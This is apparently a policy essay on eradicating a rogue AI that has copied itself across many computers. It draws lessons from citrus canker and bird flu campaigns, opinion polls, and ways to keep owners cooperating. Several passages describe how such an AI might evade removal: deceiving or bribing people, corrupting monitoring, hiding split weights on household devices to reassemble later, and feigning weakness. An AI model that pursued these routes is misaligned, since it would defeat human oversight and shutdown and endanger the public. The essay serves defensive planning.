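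Unlike a felled tree, a wiped computer returned to its owner can catch the same infection again. Suppose each copy would start three others if every computer were vulnerable. If technicians wipe 80 percent of all computers but repair the security flaw on only half of those, only 40 percent are protected. R, the number of new copies each copy starts, is then 3 × 0.6, or 1.8, so the number of copies would drop after the wiping and then grow again. If technicians repaired the flaw on every computer they wiped, R would be 0.6 and the copies would die out.

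Investigators also could not identify suspected computers by drawing a circle on a map, because copies of an AI would spread through network connections and stolen passwords. A Florida homeowner could at least check whether a tree stood within 1,900 feet of an infected one. The owner of a suspected computer would have to trust an analysis of network records, parts of which the authorities might keep secret so that the AI could not learn from them. That would probably make owners more suspicious. Opposition might also be harder to organise locally, because the affected owners would not all live in the same few streets.

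A disease cannot argue with the people trying to eradicate it, but Gruetzemacher expects that a rogue AI confined to a few machines might still use persuasion or deception to avoid removal. Colgan et al. make a related point about the officials and managers who would order a shutdown, whose plans could fail because someone is unwilling to act, because the monitoring gives false information, or because people cannot agree in time that the AI is out of control. A capable AI would try to cause all of these failures together, so planners should not treat them as independent accidents.

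An AI could also approach owners directly, although this goes beyond what either source claims. It could offer them money, help them draft lawsuits or tell them the truth about false alarms. In the earlier hypothetical scan of a million computers, about 91 percent of the machines that investigators wiped were clean. An AI could turn people against the campaign just by publicising that figure. Some owners might also grow attached to an AI that talked to them, as much of Britain did to Phoenix the calf.

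### Danger to life and public opinion

People may put up with more when their lives are at risk. Hong Kong met little resistance when it killed all its chickens in 1997, after a new virus began killing people. Canker, by contrast, harmed no one who ate the fruit. But bird flu can also kill people, and protesters still camped at the ostrich farm in Edgewood. The danger has to seem close, and a rogue AI that had not yet hurt anyone might seem as remote a threat as the Edgewood virus did.

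Polls suggest that Americans like the idea of an off switch for AI. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey by a think tank that favours regulating AI, reports that more than four in five of 1,007 likely voters wanted companies to build the most powerful systems only with a guaranteed off switch. That view held across parties and age groups. Support for federal oversight was less stable, ranging from 59 to 78 percent depending on the wording.

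Data centres are unpopular too. In an Economist/YouGov poll reported in *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (Draeger, 2026), 60 percent of respondents would oppose a new one in their community and 24 percent would support it. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey found 49 percent against new construction in their area, 21 percent in favour and the rest neutral. A company that refused to close a data centre might therefore get less sympathy than a family defending an orange tree.

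None of these questions were about giving up something of one's own. Someone who wants an off switch for a technology company's model might still refuse to let a stranger wipe their laptop. Someone who opposes a new data centre might also object to closing one that handles their bank account. A more useful poll would measure how many people would accept a specific loss, such as going without their computer for a week if there were a one-in-ten chance that it held a copy of the AI.

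### Living with rogue AI

Endemic management of rogue AI would mean accepting that some copies survive and limiting what they can do. *Environments for killing AIs* proposes a version of this, in which an AI counts as killed once it is no longer a threat, even if copies remain. Most internet-connected devices would be little use to a rogue AI, so defenders could concentrate on the roughly one million office and campus networks with serious computing power. If enough owners of these networks watched for unexplained use of their machines and rented their spare capacity to trustworthy AI systems, those systems would have more resources than the rogue AI.

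A commenter on the essay objected that an AI able to survive attempts to delete it would also find a way to regain access. The estimate of a million targets is out of date, because a good home computer can now run a smaller model.

Gruetzemacher also accepts that a confined AI may survive for a time, as long as it cannot act freely, but describes how it might come back. Before its defeat, the AI could split its weights among many household devices and leave behind a small program that monitored the news. When restrictions seemed to be easing, the program would reassemble the AI. It would run slowly, but it would know why its first attempt had failed. The surest defence would be to keep some restrictions indefinitely, such as restoring electricity but not the internet, or to replace the affected hardware. Gruetzemacher doubts that leaders would choose this unless the incident had come close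 to threatening human survival.

A milder kind of endemic management would arguably be bearable. People already live with computer viruses and online fraud, which nobody expects to eradicate. Surviving copies of a rogue AI would have to steal or buy computing power, while defenders could use whole data centres and newer models. A copy that could not improve itself would fall further behind every year. Florida's growers kept producing fruit after canker became endemic, although the disease cost them money every season.

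The argument against tolerating surviving copies is that a capable AI, unlike canker, could study the defenses against it, wait for a mistake or improve itself. A single success might be irreversible. Even if the copies had only a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the chance over 50 years would be about 40 percent. Defenders would also have to monitor other people's computers permanently. The essay itself asks how anyone could persuade people to trust a "Watcher" with so much control over their data, and Florida's homeowners objected to far less intrusive searches of their gardens.

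The choice should therefore depend more on what the AI can do than on how many copies exist. A thousand copies of a weak model may be a nuisance, while one copy of a system that can outwit every defender may be intolerable. Gruetzemacher suggests using drastic measures only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause. By that standard, closing data centres to remove the last copies of a weak model would be a mistake. Closing them to remove a very capable model could be justified even if most of the buildings turned out to be clean. However, officials might not know how capable the AI was, and a capable AI would have good reason to seem weak.

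### Measures that would give owners less reason to refuse

Better tests would do the most to reduce the number of innocent owners who lose something. In the scan of a million computers, the test flagged 950 infected machines and 9,990 clean ones. If investigators disconnected all of these and gave them a second test with the same accuracy but independent errors, they would then wipe about 900 infected machines and only 100 clean ones. However, the second test would wrongly clear about 48 infected machines, so investigators should keep watching the machines it cleared.

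The second test has to work differently from the first. Anthropic's monitor missed the same half of its simulated attacks in all ten trials, so running it again would not have helped. Letting outsiders try to defeat the tests in advance would also be sensible. Axios reports that METR found several previously unknown weaknesses when it spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system.

Owners would have less reason to go to court if officials disconnected the machine first and a technically qualified reviewer could examine it within a day or two. British vets who visited farms spared many of them without stopping the campaign, whereas Florida's homeowners had almost no grounds for appeal except distance. For hospitals and other services that cannot go offline, officials would need to arrange replacement equipment before disconnecting anything.

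Governments should also set payment rates in advance and pay owners when the technician arrives. A levy on large AI developers could fund the payments, so that the companies that profit from the technology would bear some of the bystanders' losses. As in the earlier poultry example, only owners who reported promptly would be paid.

Technicians could copy an owner's files before wiping the machine, check the files for hidden copies of the AI, and return both with the machine's security flaw repaired. Gruetzemacher recommends running restarted systems in a limited "safe mode" until investigators are sure the threat has gone. The exercises in Sobel's amendment would cover only data centres, but officials could also rehearse a clean-up with a few thousand home users. Volunteers would be more cooperative than most people, so if many dropped out when they learned what they would have to hand over,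 the plan would need changing.
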